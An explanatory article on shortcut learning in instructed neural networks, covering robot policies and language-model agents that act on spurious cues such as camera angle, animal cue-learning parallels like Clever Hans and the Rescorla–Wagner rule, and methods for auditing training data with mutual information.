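# Spurious correlations in neural networks performing instructed tasks

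## What it means for an instructed network to rely on the wrong cue

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the right answer and a feature that the task does not require. A network that relies on the feature can score well, but it fails when the link no longer holds. A network that carries out instructions can use such a feature, called a cue, in place of the instruction. A learned rule that does this is a shortcut. For example, if every demonstration of one task came from the left-hand camera and every demonstration of another came from the right, the camera angle would identify the task as reliably as the words do. When the cue and the instruction disagree, a network with a shortcut often competently performs a different task from the one it was given.

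A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. A program runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that grows with the network's errors), changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats the process. The loss doesn't take into account why an output was right.

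In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three robot policies in simulation. A policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. All three were trained on data from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes that different groups had collected separately. When instructed to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one part of the pool, all three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in another part. Xing and colleagues attribute this to visual features of the scene, though they did not establish which ones.

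Xing and colleagues also built a small version in which the cue was known, using π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. VLAs are built from models already trained on large collections of images and text, and their designers expect them to retain knowledge of which words go with which objects. The researchers trained π0 further on 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag there, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags lay on the table throughout. When the instruction named the snack bag but the image came from the left-hand camera, the robot carried out the tissue-bag task.

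### The intended policy and the shortcut policy

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation with four variables. T is the task that the instruction specifies. U is the visual information the robot needs to do it, such as the positions of the bags and the plate. Z is the irrelevant cue, here the camera angle, and A is the action. The intended policy, π(A | U, T), chooses the action from the visual information and the instructed task. The shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), uses the cue in place of the task. Both policies use U, so a robot following the shortcut looks capable even when it fails, because it still has to find a bag and close its gripper around it.

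The shortcut becomes available when T and Z are statistically dependent in the training data, meaning their mutual information I(T; Z) is greater than zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Two tasks and two cues make four combinations, but the bag demonstrations covered only two, with each task always paired with its own cue.

| Instruction | Left camera | Right camera |
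|---|---|---|
| Place the tissue bag | **Seen in training.** Both policies take the tissue bag. | **Crossed test.** Intended policy: tissue bag. Shortcut policy: snack bag. |
| Place the snack bag | **Crossed test.** Intended policy: snack bag. Shortcut policy: tissue bag. | **Seen in training.** Both policies take the snack bag. |

On the diagonal, the angle determines the task. Let g be the lookup that maps "left" to "tissue bag" and "right" to "snack bag". In every training example T equals g(Z), so a policy that applies the intended rule to g(Z) produces the same actions and incurs the same loss as one that applies it to T. More demonstrations of the same two kinds would not distinguish these policies. Neither would the usual check on held-out examples, because those come from the same two cells. That check is in-distribution, meaning that it keeps the combinations of instruction and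 cue found in training. An out-of-distribution test changes those combinations, and a crossed test does so by pairing the instruction of one task with the cue of the other. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed episodes in which the network attempts the task indicated by the cue.

The pairing need not be perfect. *APT* (2026) derives a bound for the case where the image nearly determines the instruction, leaving at most a small uncertainty ε. Given the image, the instruction cannot tell a network more about the right action than the network could still learn about the instruction itself, so the benefit of reading it is at most ε. If L is the lowest loss that a policy can reach,

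L(image and instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(image and instruction) + ε.

If two tasks are equally common, the camera angle matches the task in 99 out of 100 demonstrations, and there is no other visual clue, then knowing the angle leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the task. A fair coin toss has one bit. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore loses at most about 0.08 bits of information.

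*APT* then argues that gradient descent favours the image-only policy because it is simpler. The bound shows only that a network loses little by taking this shortcut. Whether a given network does so has to be tested, and when Gerigk and colleagues trained six VLAs on the same demonstrations, the average shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

A test that includes crossed cases can still hide the problem if it reports only the average error. Suppose 95 of every 100 test episodes lie on the diagonal, and the policy always follows the cue and makes no other errors. Its average error is 5%, but its error in each crossed cell is 100%. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, therefore treats each combination of right answer and cue as a group, and defines reliance on the cue as the worst group's error minus the average error. In this example, the difference is 95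 percentage points.

### Instructions, prompts and rewards

A VLA receives its task as a written sentence and its evidence mostly as pictures, so instruction and cue usually arrive through different channels. In a language model agent, both arrive in the prompt. Such an agent is a text-generating network that developers allow to call tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and act on the results. Its prompt holds the instruction and everything else the model has to read, including the question, formatting marks and tool descriptions. Any of these can serve as a cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, factual questions came with a pair of answer tags during training and typically required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers appended the same tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

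That agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network's attempts earn a numerical score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some networks are given a reward but no statement of the task. For example, a simulated vehicle might earn reward for parking in charging bays, in a world where every bay adjoins a yellow wall. It may learn to park beside yellow walls. A tester can separate the bay from the wall and watch where the vehicle goes, but nothing in the vehicle's input specifies which of the two it should seek. The tester can judge that it went wrong only by what its designers intended. An instruction puts at least part of that intention into the input, where a tester can vary it while keeping the scene the same.

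### Incapacity and ambiguous wording

A network that fails a crossed test may simply be unable to do the task under those conditions. Gerigk and colleagues encountered this problem with two simulated tasks from LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark, where each task had its own, very different camera angle. They counted a trial as a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong task's bowl.

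A small VLA called MiniVLA succeeded in 50% of episodes on the trained pairings and in none on the crossed ones, where it went to the wrong bowl every time, a shortcut rate of 100%. Another, SmolVLA, succeeded in 62% on the trained pairings and only 10% on the crossed ones, but its shortcut rate was zero. Although both had low success rates on the crossed pairings, SmolVLA failed without going to the wrong bowl, which suggests it had trouble executing the movement from an unfamiliar angle.

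SmolVLA can still rely on a shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a familiar scene but requested a different object in it, and their SmolVLA returned to the place where the scene's original task had sent it. A finding of "no shortcut" applies to one trained network and one cue, and it is a poor guide to other networks with the same model name.

An ambiguous instruction produces another kind of error. Suppose a snack bag and a tissue bag lie on the table and the instruction is "place the bag on the plate". A robot that takes the tissue bag when the snack bag was wanted has acted on a reasonable reading of the words, and a clearer instruction, such as "place the snack bag on the plate", should fix the error. A policy that acts on the camera angle will take the tissue bag under either wording, because its behaviour depends little on T.

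A network can respond to its instruction and still rely on a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 and two related VLAs did respond to a changed request, but mostly by reaching for the place where the named object had stood in training, even when another object now occupied it. In the notation above, these policies use T and neglect part of U, because they infer the location from the words when they should read it from the image. A shortcut can therefore displace the relevant evidence as well as the instruction, and a test that only checks whether new words produce new behaviour will miss shortcuts of this kind.

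### "Shortcut" and "spurious" as technical terms

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but do not carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The phenomenon was already known by other names, including the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human questions. Geirhos and colleagues added a way to place shortcuts among all the rules a network might learn. Some rules solve the training examples, some of those also solve new examples from the same distribution, and fewer still keep working when the distribution changes in ways that the intended solution would survive. A shortcut passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one, whereas an overfitted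 rule already fails in-distribution.

In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network learned position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once position no longer matched the category. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training pictures could have shown that people meant shape. An instructed robot's case is slightly different because its input includes a statement of the task. But the demonstrations on the diagonal of the table give the robot no more reason to use that statement than the training pictures gave the network to use shape.

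Later writers have tried to make the definition exact. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut exists when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. By this definition, even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and so can one that holds in the real world, where waterbirds do appear on water more often than landbirds. The background would be relevant, however, if the task were to classify birds by their habitat. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that the field still had no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

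Researchers call correlations "spurious" for several different reasons. In statistics, the settled meaning is a correlation that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 65 machine learning papers and found that researchers tend to judge correlations by other standards, of which they distinguish four.

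- **Relevance**: a model should use only correlations that bear on the task.
- **Generalizability**: it should use only those that hold on unseen data.
- **Human-likeness**: it should use only those that a person would use for the same task.
- **Harmfulness**: it should use none that do social or ethical harm.

All four often lead to the same conclusion. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token. Technicians place the token on the patient before an X-ray, and its position differed between hospitals. The token is unrelated to the lungs, the pattern fails at a new hospital, no physician would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

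Bell and Wang's example of toxicity detection shows that a cue can meet one standard and fail another. Online abuse falls heavily on minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with toxic comments. Bell and Wang regard this correlation as true and stable, and a filter that uses it may well hold up on new data, which would meet the standard of generalizability. The filter fails the standard of harmfulness because it penalises innocent comments that merely mention these groups, and some systems have rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. Relevance depends on the task. A mention of a group does not make a comment abusive, so it is irrelevant to judging the comment, though it might be quite relevant to predicting which discussions will need a moderator.

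From here on, "spurious" has the relevance sense: a correlation is spurious when it ties the right behaviour to a feature that is neither called for by the instruction nor part of the evidence needed to carry it out. Bell and Wang object that this standard presupposes a clear specification of the task, which image classification seldom has. Instructed networks have at least a partial specification, because they are given an instruction. The closest alternative is to call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalize. Crossed tests do use such failures to expose shortcuts, but this works less well as a definition. If the snack-bag robot only ever worked with the camera on the right and only snack bags to place, its shortcut would never cause an error, but the robot would still be acting on the camera's position.

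Deciding whether a cue is wrong still takes some judgement. The answer tags in *Spurious Tool Use* count as a wrong cue because the agent should choose its tool according to what the question requires. If a developer had introduced the tags as a command to search the web, they would regard the same behaviour as following instructions.

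## Animals that learned the wrong cue, and what the comparison explains

Psychologists observed animals using shortcuts long before anyone trained a neural network, and they call this unintended cue learning. They also developed a theory of how stimuli compete during learning. Its central equation is the same as gradient descent in a very simple network, so the theory offers an initial explanation of why a learner might rely on a cue when following the instruction would work equally well.

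### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping a forefoot. His owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to add, read numbers and work out dates, and rewarded correct answers with a piece of bread or carrot. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) reported the experiments that explained the performance.

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When he held up number cards that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. The two conditions alternated, so tiredness or a strange setting could not account for the difference. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners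 knew the sum.

The next experiments varied whether Hans could see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how easily results can mislead when a cue is only partly removed. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see. By his count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which would have made vision look unnecessary.

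Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and they jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Von Osten did not know he was making either movement.

Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, did not move until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. The tests with hidden cards had shown only that Hans needed help from the questioner. These crossed tests, in which the words specified one number and the posture another, showed that the help came from the posture, because Pfungst could use it to choose the wrong answer in advance.

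The robot that picked up the wrong bag could place either bag, and its error was in choosing between them. But Hans could not count at all, and the instruction seems not to have influenced his tapping. He would start tapping whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, even if no one had asked him a question.

### The maze rats

Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that learned to navigate a maze, apparently by the colours of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually telling the paints apart by smell, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story comes from a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. It includes no count of rats or trials, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.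 Unlike Hans's cue, which came from the questioners' behaviour, the smell came from the material the experimenters had used to create the intended signal.

### Pigeons that had already learned something else

Neither story explains why an animal learns one stimulus and neglects another. To find out, researchers have to control what the animal learned earlier. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) describes such an experiment, in which pigeons earned food by pecking the key assigned to a photograph.

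In the first phase, the photographs in each category were split at random among the keys, so the birds had to memorise individual pictures. The researchers then dropped half the trials so that the remaining photographs in each category all belonged to the same key, and a bird could now succeed by recognising the category. Control birds had only this second phase. When both groups saw new objects from the same categories, the birds that had memorised pictures first did worse, although they had received the same category training. People showed the same effect.

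Soto and Wasserman explain the result by prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets. The experienced birds already knew the right key for every remaining picture, so they made few errors and had little reason to learn about categories. Psychologists call this blocking, which happens when what an animal has already learned about one stimulus prevents it from learning about another that appears with it.

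Stimuli can also interfere with each other when an animal first meets them together. In overshadowing, each of two informative stimuli gains less control over behaviour than it would have gained alone. One experiment that Soto and Wasserman review comes close to a crossed test. Pigeons learned to tell objects apart after seeing each one from several views. One group saw elongated objects, and the direction of the long axis happened to identify each object perfectly in the training views. On new views these birds scored below chance, while birds trained on less elongated objects scored above it. Birds that had failed to learn the objects would have scored at chance, so the lower scores suggest that these birds were following a feature that now indicated the wrong answer.

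### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that accounts for both effects. Let Vᵢ be the associative strength of stimulus i, meaning how strongly it leads the animal to expect the outcome, and let λ be the size of the outcome that actually follows. After each trial, the strength of every stimulus that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣVⱼ).

Here αᵢ is the salience of the stimulus, β is a learning rate, and the sum runs over all the stimuli present. The term in brackets is the prediction error. All the stimuli share this error, so the others can't learn what one of them already predicts, an effect called cue competition. An older kind of rule, which strengthens a stimulus whenever it occurs together with the outcome, would not produce this effect.

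Gradient descent produces the same rule in a linear network. Such a network multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so its response is y = Σwⱼxⱼ. Take half the squared error, ½(λ − y)², as the loss. Its slope with respect to wᵢ is −xᵢ(λ − y). Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope by a step of size η, so

Δwᵢ = η xᵢ (λ − y).

Now let Vᵢ = wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of input i to the response. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives

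ΔVᵢ = η xᵢ² (λ − ΣVⱼ).

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with β = η and αᵢ = xᵢ². The salience of an input is its squared size.

In 1988, Rescorla called the networks' learning rule "virtually identical" to his own model (quoted in Rothschild, 2026, *The New Associationism*).

### A worked example

Suppose a network has to choose between two tasks. A response of +1 means the first task and −1 the second, and the sign of an intermediate response shows which task the network attempts. The instruction is an input of +1 or −1. The cue is an input of +2 or −2, and in training it always agrees with the instruction. Because the cue is twice as large as the instruction, it has four times the salience.

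With both weights starting at zero and η = 0.1, the contributions on a first-task example develop like this:

| Updates | Instruction | Cue | Response | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The cue gains four times as much as the instruction at every update, so the cue ends with 0.8 of the control and the instruction with 0.2. The instruction would have reached 1 if trained alone, and its reduction by the cue is called overshadowing. In a crossed test, with the first task's instruction and the second task's cue, the response is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the network performs the second task.

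If the network had learned the cue alone first, the cue would contribute 1. When the instruction was then added, the error would already be zero and the instruction would gain nothing, which is blocking. The crossed response would be −1. Making the instruction more prominent at that point would not help much, because its salience multiplies an error close to zero. *PALMS* (2026), which presents a simulator for models of conditioning, reports a similar result in which blocking remained strong under the Rescorla–Wagner rule when the experimenters raised the salience of the blocked stimulus. If the network had instead learned the instruction alone first, the cue would have gained nothing.

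A small number of exceptions can remove the shortcut, but only after long training. Suppose the cue contradicts the instruction in one of every hundred training examples. The only pair of weights that fits every example then gives the instruction full control and the cue none, and gradient descent will eventually find it. But in this example the network learns what the instruction and cue have in common about 156 times as fast as it learns to separate them. By the time it has fitted the ordinary examples, its mean squared error has dropped from 1 to about 0.026, but its crossed response is still about −0.6, so stopping training there would leave the shortcut nearly intact.

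Cue competition also occurs in nonlinear networks. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) built a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) from simulated neurons that each correct their own prediction errors. The network reproduced blocking, overshadowing and effects of salience. However, the simple formula for salience doesn't apply to nonlinear networks, because they can amplify a small input or ignore a large one.

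### What carries over to attention

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers retrieve information from earlier in the prompt. These models can form associations during training, when gradient descent builds them into the weights, or within a single prompt, for instance from a list of examples. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) studies how associations form within a prompt.

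Some newer attention layers store what they read in a table of numbers, S. Each item arrives as a key k, which works like the stimulus, and a value v, which works like the outcome. A layer called DeltaNet updates its table by

S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS),

where kS is what the table already predicts for that key. Qiao shows that this matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule term for term. It follows that DeltaNet should show blocking, and by an amount that can be calculated. Define the blocking index as 1 minus the response to the blocked stimulus divided by the response to an unblocked control. With separate, equally strong stimuli, a learning rate of 0.3 and eight earlier pairings, the index is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94.

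Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which keeps every earlier item and averages their values, weighted by how well each item matches the current query. Softmax attention has no running prediction to correct. Qiao trained small models on generic association tasks and then tested them for blocking. One-layer DeltaNet models scored 0.259 and softmax models 0.006, on an index with a different scale from the calculated one. So an early pairing in a prompt does not seem to stop a softmax model from learning a redundant one later.

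Softmax models may still learn shortcuts, because gradient descent trains their weights using an error that the inputs share. Qiao limits the correspondence to associations formed within the prompt, and the trained models had at most two layers. The difference may still matter for corrections made in a prompt. When a stimulus was paired with a new outcome, DeltaNet kept only 6.5% of the old association, while softmax attention kept 68% and blended it with the new one. Large models such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear now combine softmax attention with error-correcting layers, and these small experiments don't show how that combination behaves.

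### An instruction is more than another stimulus

The worked example treats an instruction as a constant push towards one task, but in a real scene the instruction determines which visible object matters. Suppose the tissue bag and the snack bag can swap places. The instruction is coded as +1 for the tissue bag and −1 for the snack bag, and the layout as +1 when the tissue bag is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The arm should move left when the two numbers match and right when they differ, so the correct movement is their product, where +1 means left and −1 means right.

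No weighted sum of the instruction and the layout can produce the correct movement. Over the four combinations, neither input alone correlates with the correct movement, and the best a linear network can do is set both weights to zero. Psychologists call this kind of task a conditional discrimination, because one stimulus determines what another means. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can handle it only if the theorist adds a further stimulus for each combination, such as "tissue bag requested and tissue bag on the left". A deep network has to construct something equivalent in its intermediate layers.

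However, a policy that relies on the camera angle also has to combine it with the layout. The two combinations still compete to reduce the same error, so the argument about competition still holds, but the numbers no longer apply. Salience now depends on how easily a network can form each combination, and the size of the inputs is a poor guide to that. Salience therefore has to be measured, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with maze agents trained on goals of a fixed colour and shape.

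In one procedure described by Soto and Wasserman, the keys available to a pigeon resembled an instruction. A photograph of a person sometimes appeared with four keys, for sorting objects into people, flowers, cars and chairs, and sometimes with two different keys, for sorting them into natural and artificial. The birds learned both tasks. But because the tasks used different keys, a bird could succeed by separately associating the photograph with each correct key. It did not have to let one stimulus change the meaning of another, as a robot must when a word determines whether the same arm movement is right or wrong.

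### How reliable is blocking?

The animal evidence also doesn't always fit the equation. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported 15 experiments with rodents that all failed to produce blocking. This posed a problem because the effect had become a standard test for theories of learning. Fabian Soto, who co-wrote the pigeon review, replied in 2018 that current theory predicts when blocking should fail. The prediction depends on whether the two stimuli use the same sense, such as two sounds, or different senses, such as a sound and a light, and 10 of the 15 experiments had used the same sense. The original team maintained in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that researchers lacked insight into the conditions blocking requires.

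Qiao's calculations give Soto's point some support. When two stimuli overlapped heavily and the pair acted partly as a new stimulus, the blocking index fell from about 0.94 to 0.10 without any change in the learning rule. Stimuli from the same sense are plausibly more alike. But five failures involved stimuli from different senses, so similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

Overshadowing also varies. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions that weaken it in animals, including long training and weak links between stimulus and outcome. The effect of long training conflicts with the equation. In the worked example, the instruction's value would stay at 0.2 however long training continued, because no error remains to change it.

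Animals, too, sometimes learn in ways the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not allow. The rule updates associations only for stimuli that are present. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes backward blocking, in which rats first learn that a light and a tone together lead to a reward and then that the light alone does. Afterwards they respond less to the tone, although it was absent from the second phase. Some psychologists take this revision as a sign that the animal is reasoning about causes.

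A linear network trained by gradient descent would not make that revision, because a weight does not change when its input is zero. Suppose a developer trained the network in the worked example further with the cue blanked out. The instruction's contribution would rise from 0.2 to 1, but the cue's would stay at 0.8. The crossed response would then be +0.2, just enough to choose the right task, and a slightly stronger cue could reverse it. A rat that revised its earlier learning would also have reduced the cue's contribution.

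The failures in rodents do not affect the derivation of cue competition from gradient descent, which is algebraic and does not rely on animal results. They do weaken inferences from animals to networks, and from networks to animals, in cases the derivation does not cover. Whether a deep network will show blocking on a particular training set therefore needs to be tested on that network.

### Needs, senses and inherited biases

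An animal's needs affect how much it values a reward, so a hungry horse values food more than a full one does. Developers, by contrast, fix a network's loss in advance. An animal can also go looking for a cue. Hans strained to see around his blinders, and he tore at his lines when anyone tried to tie him, which he had never done before. A robot policy trained on recorded demonstrations cannot look around for cues during training, because it receives only what the camera recorded.

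Evolution has also shaped what each species notices, so salience depends on the learner as well as the stimulus. In the maze, a smell that people overlooked was more useful to a rat than the colour they had intended it to see. This suggests a qualification to a claim by Ivan Pavlov, who founded the study of conditioning with his experiments on salivating dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* quotes him as writing that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will" could become a conditioned stimulus.

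A bias that seems inherited can be an effect of training, though. When researchers split the photographs of one category between two keys, pigeons first learned which two keys went with the category and only later learned which key went with each picture, even though this earned them less food. Soto and Wasserman can explain the preference without assuming that it evolved. Features shared by a whole category appear on many more trials than the details of any one picture, so their associations strengthen faster. By the same reasoning, a camera angle that appears in every demonstration of a task could gain an advantage over an instruction that appears in many different wordings.

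Networks have biases of their own, which come largely from their architecture. In the stars and moons example, the network that learned to use position was fully connected, so it could give different weights to different parts of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same operations everywhere in an image. We could not have predicted this difference between architectures from evidence about rats.

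### Associationism and its limits

Rothschild argues that the success of deep learning supports a modest version of associationism, the view that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. One procedure, the gradual correction of errors by gradient descent, now underlies systems that recognise images, produce language and play games. Even systems that learn from reward do so partly by learning to predict it. Associationists had long hoped for a single mechanism of this kind, but their critics said it would be too weak to account for reasoning or language. Rothschild thinks that objection is close to collapse.

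If he is right, the mechanism that makes networks capable should also produce shortcuts, because an error-correcting learner uses whatever reduces its error.

The traditional reply is that associations lack the structure that instructions depend on. An association between two ideas means only that one tends to bring the other to mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, associating "green" with "toucan" is not the same as thinking that a toucan is green. "Put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" contain the same words, so a learner that stored only links between those words and certain movements could not tell the instructions apart. A network that reliably carries out both must have learned more than such links.

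Rothschild can accept this, because his claim is about the learning process, and he denies that what it produces is associative. He also grants that architectures such as the transformer contribute structure that no associationist foresaw. These qualifications make his position easier to defend but less informative about shortcuts, because it explains how a network could come to rely on a cue but not whether the trained network treats that cue as a mere trigger or as one consideration among several.

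*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) takes the opposite view of the trained model. It argues that the transitions between a language model's states are probably associative, because only extinction or counterconditioning can change them directly. Extinction means presenting a stimulus without its usual outcome until the response fades, and counterconditioning means pairing the stimulus with a different outcome. Rational intervention, such as offering a reason, supposedly cannot change the transitions.

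This seems too strong as a claim about everything a language model does, because current models readily revise an answer when someone points out a mistake. It is more plausible for a single shortcut, such as that of the agent that searched the web whenever it saw certain answer tags. An experiment could test this by telling the agent in its prompt that the tags carry no information about which tool to use. If the agent keeps searching, the shortcut behaves like an association. If it stops, the result is ambiguous, because the added sentence may have overridden the link between tag and search without removing it. In that case the agent should start searching again once the sentence is gone.

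## Auditing the training data for cues that can replace the instruction

A cue can replace the instruction during training only if it predicts the instruction in the training data. Developers can measure how well each cue does this before they train a network, and the results apply to every network trained on the same data. Only a test on a trained network can show whether it relies on a cue.

### Listing the factors

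An audit starts with a list of everything that varies between episodes: the words of the instruction, the objects and their positions, the camera angle, the background, the lighting, the robot, and who recorded the demonstrations and when. Xing and colleagues divide such factors into u, which causally influence the right action, and v, which do not. A tablecloth is easy to classify, but an object the robot may need to handle is harder. To open a drawer, a robot has to find the handle, so the drawer is relevant to the movement. But if drawers appear only in episodes about drawers, the robot can also identify the task by seeing one, when it should rely on the instruction. It therefore helps to record separately whether each factor should affect the choice of task and whether it should affect the movement.

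The audit also needs to split each instruction into parts, because one word can predict another. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye et al., 2026) divides instructions into verb, size, colour, object and location. Its simulated tabletop has six options for each of the first four and five for location, which allows 6,480 instructions. Real datasets cover far fewer combinations. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) reports that RT-1, a large collection of kitchen demonstrations, contains 577 distinct instructions made from 49 words. These instructions often tell the robot to pick a banana but never to move one, and "knock" appears mostly with can-shaped objects. A policy trained on them could rely on the word "banana" and ignore the verb.

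A small vocabulary doesn't by itself create a shortcut. Even with only two instructions, a robot has to read the instruction to perform the right task if both occur in every scene. Wanna and colleagues examined only the text, so their counts don't measure how well the images predict the instructions.

### Measuring how well a cue predicts the instruction

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible instructions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

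H(instruction) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The unit is the bit. The conditional entropy H(instruction | cue) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the cue. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(instruction; cue) = H(instruction) − H(instruction | cue).

In the demonstrations with the two bags, H(instruction) is 1 bit. The camera angle determines the instruction, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit, the maximum.

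For a cue with only a few values, such as which camera recorded the episode, a table of counts is enough. A finer measurement, such as the exact brightness of the image, can mislead. If it differs in each of 40 demonstrations, it will seem to determine the instruction perfectly.

For whole images, developers can train a classifier to predict the instruction from the image and score it on unseen episodes. Apart from sampling error, its average log loss in bits cannot be lower than H(instruction | image), so a low loss shows that the instruction can be predicted from the image. A high loss is less informative because a better classifier might achieve a lower one. Researchers use a related test called dataset classification, in which a network predicts which dataset an image came from. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes it as a widely adopted measure of dataset bias, with applications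 from licence plates to brain scans.

A classifier can also find cues that predict the task only in combination. Suppose the robot places the tissue bag when the left camera records a white tablecloth or the right camera records a dark one, and the snack bag in the other two cases. If all four cases are equally common, neither the camera nor the tablecloth predicts the task alone, but together they determine it.

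### How much the instruction can add

The bound that *APT* applies to VLAs comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, start from the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. It can be written in two ways:

I(action; instruction | image) = H(action | image) − H(action | image, instruction)

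I(action; instruction | image) = H(instruction | image) − H(instruction | image, action).

The first line measures how much the instruction helps predict the action. The last term in the second line is an entropy and cannot be negative, so the expression is at most H(instruction | image).

| Instructions that occur with a scene | Uncertainty left by the image | Best guess from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
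| Always the same one | 0 bits | right every time |
| Two, equally common | 1 bit | right in 50% of episodes |
| Two, one of them in 5% of episodes | 0.29 bits | right in 95% of episodes |

The last figure is 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.07 + 0.22. About three quarters of it comes from the rare episodes, in which the instruction provides up to 4.3 bits of information, so those episodes supply most of the training incentive to use the instruction.

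All these values are upper bounds on how much the instruction can add to what the image already reveals about the action. If the two instructions were "pick up the cup" and "grasp the cup", the image would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the wording, but the wording would add no information about the action. An auditor should therefore group paraphrases together before calculating these values.

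Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the same bound in *LangForce* and illustrate it with an experiment. They trained a VLA on images without instructions and tested it on the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark. In three of these parts, each scene belongs to a single task.

| Part of LIBERO | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
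| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO-Goal, one scene serves ten tasks, so the first image leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about the task. The policy without instructions did about as well there as one that chose a task at random. It scored high on the other three parts, so ordinary success on those parts is very weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task.

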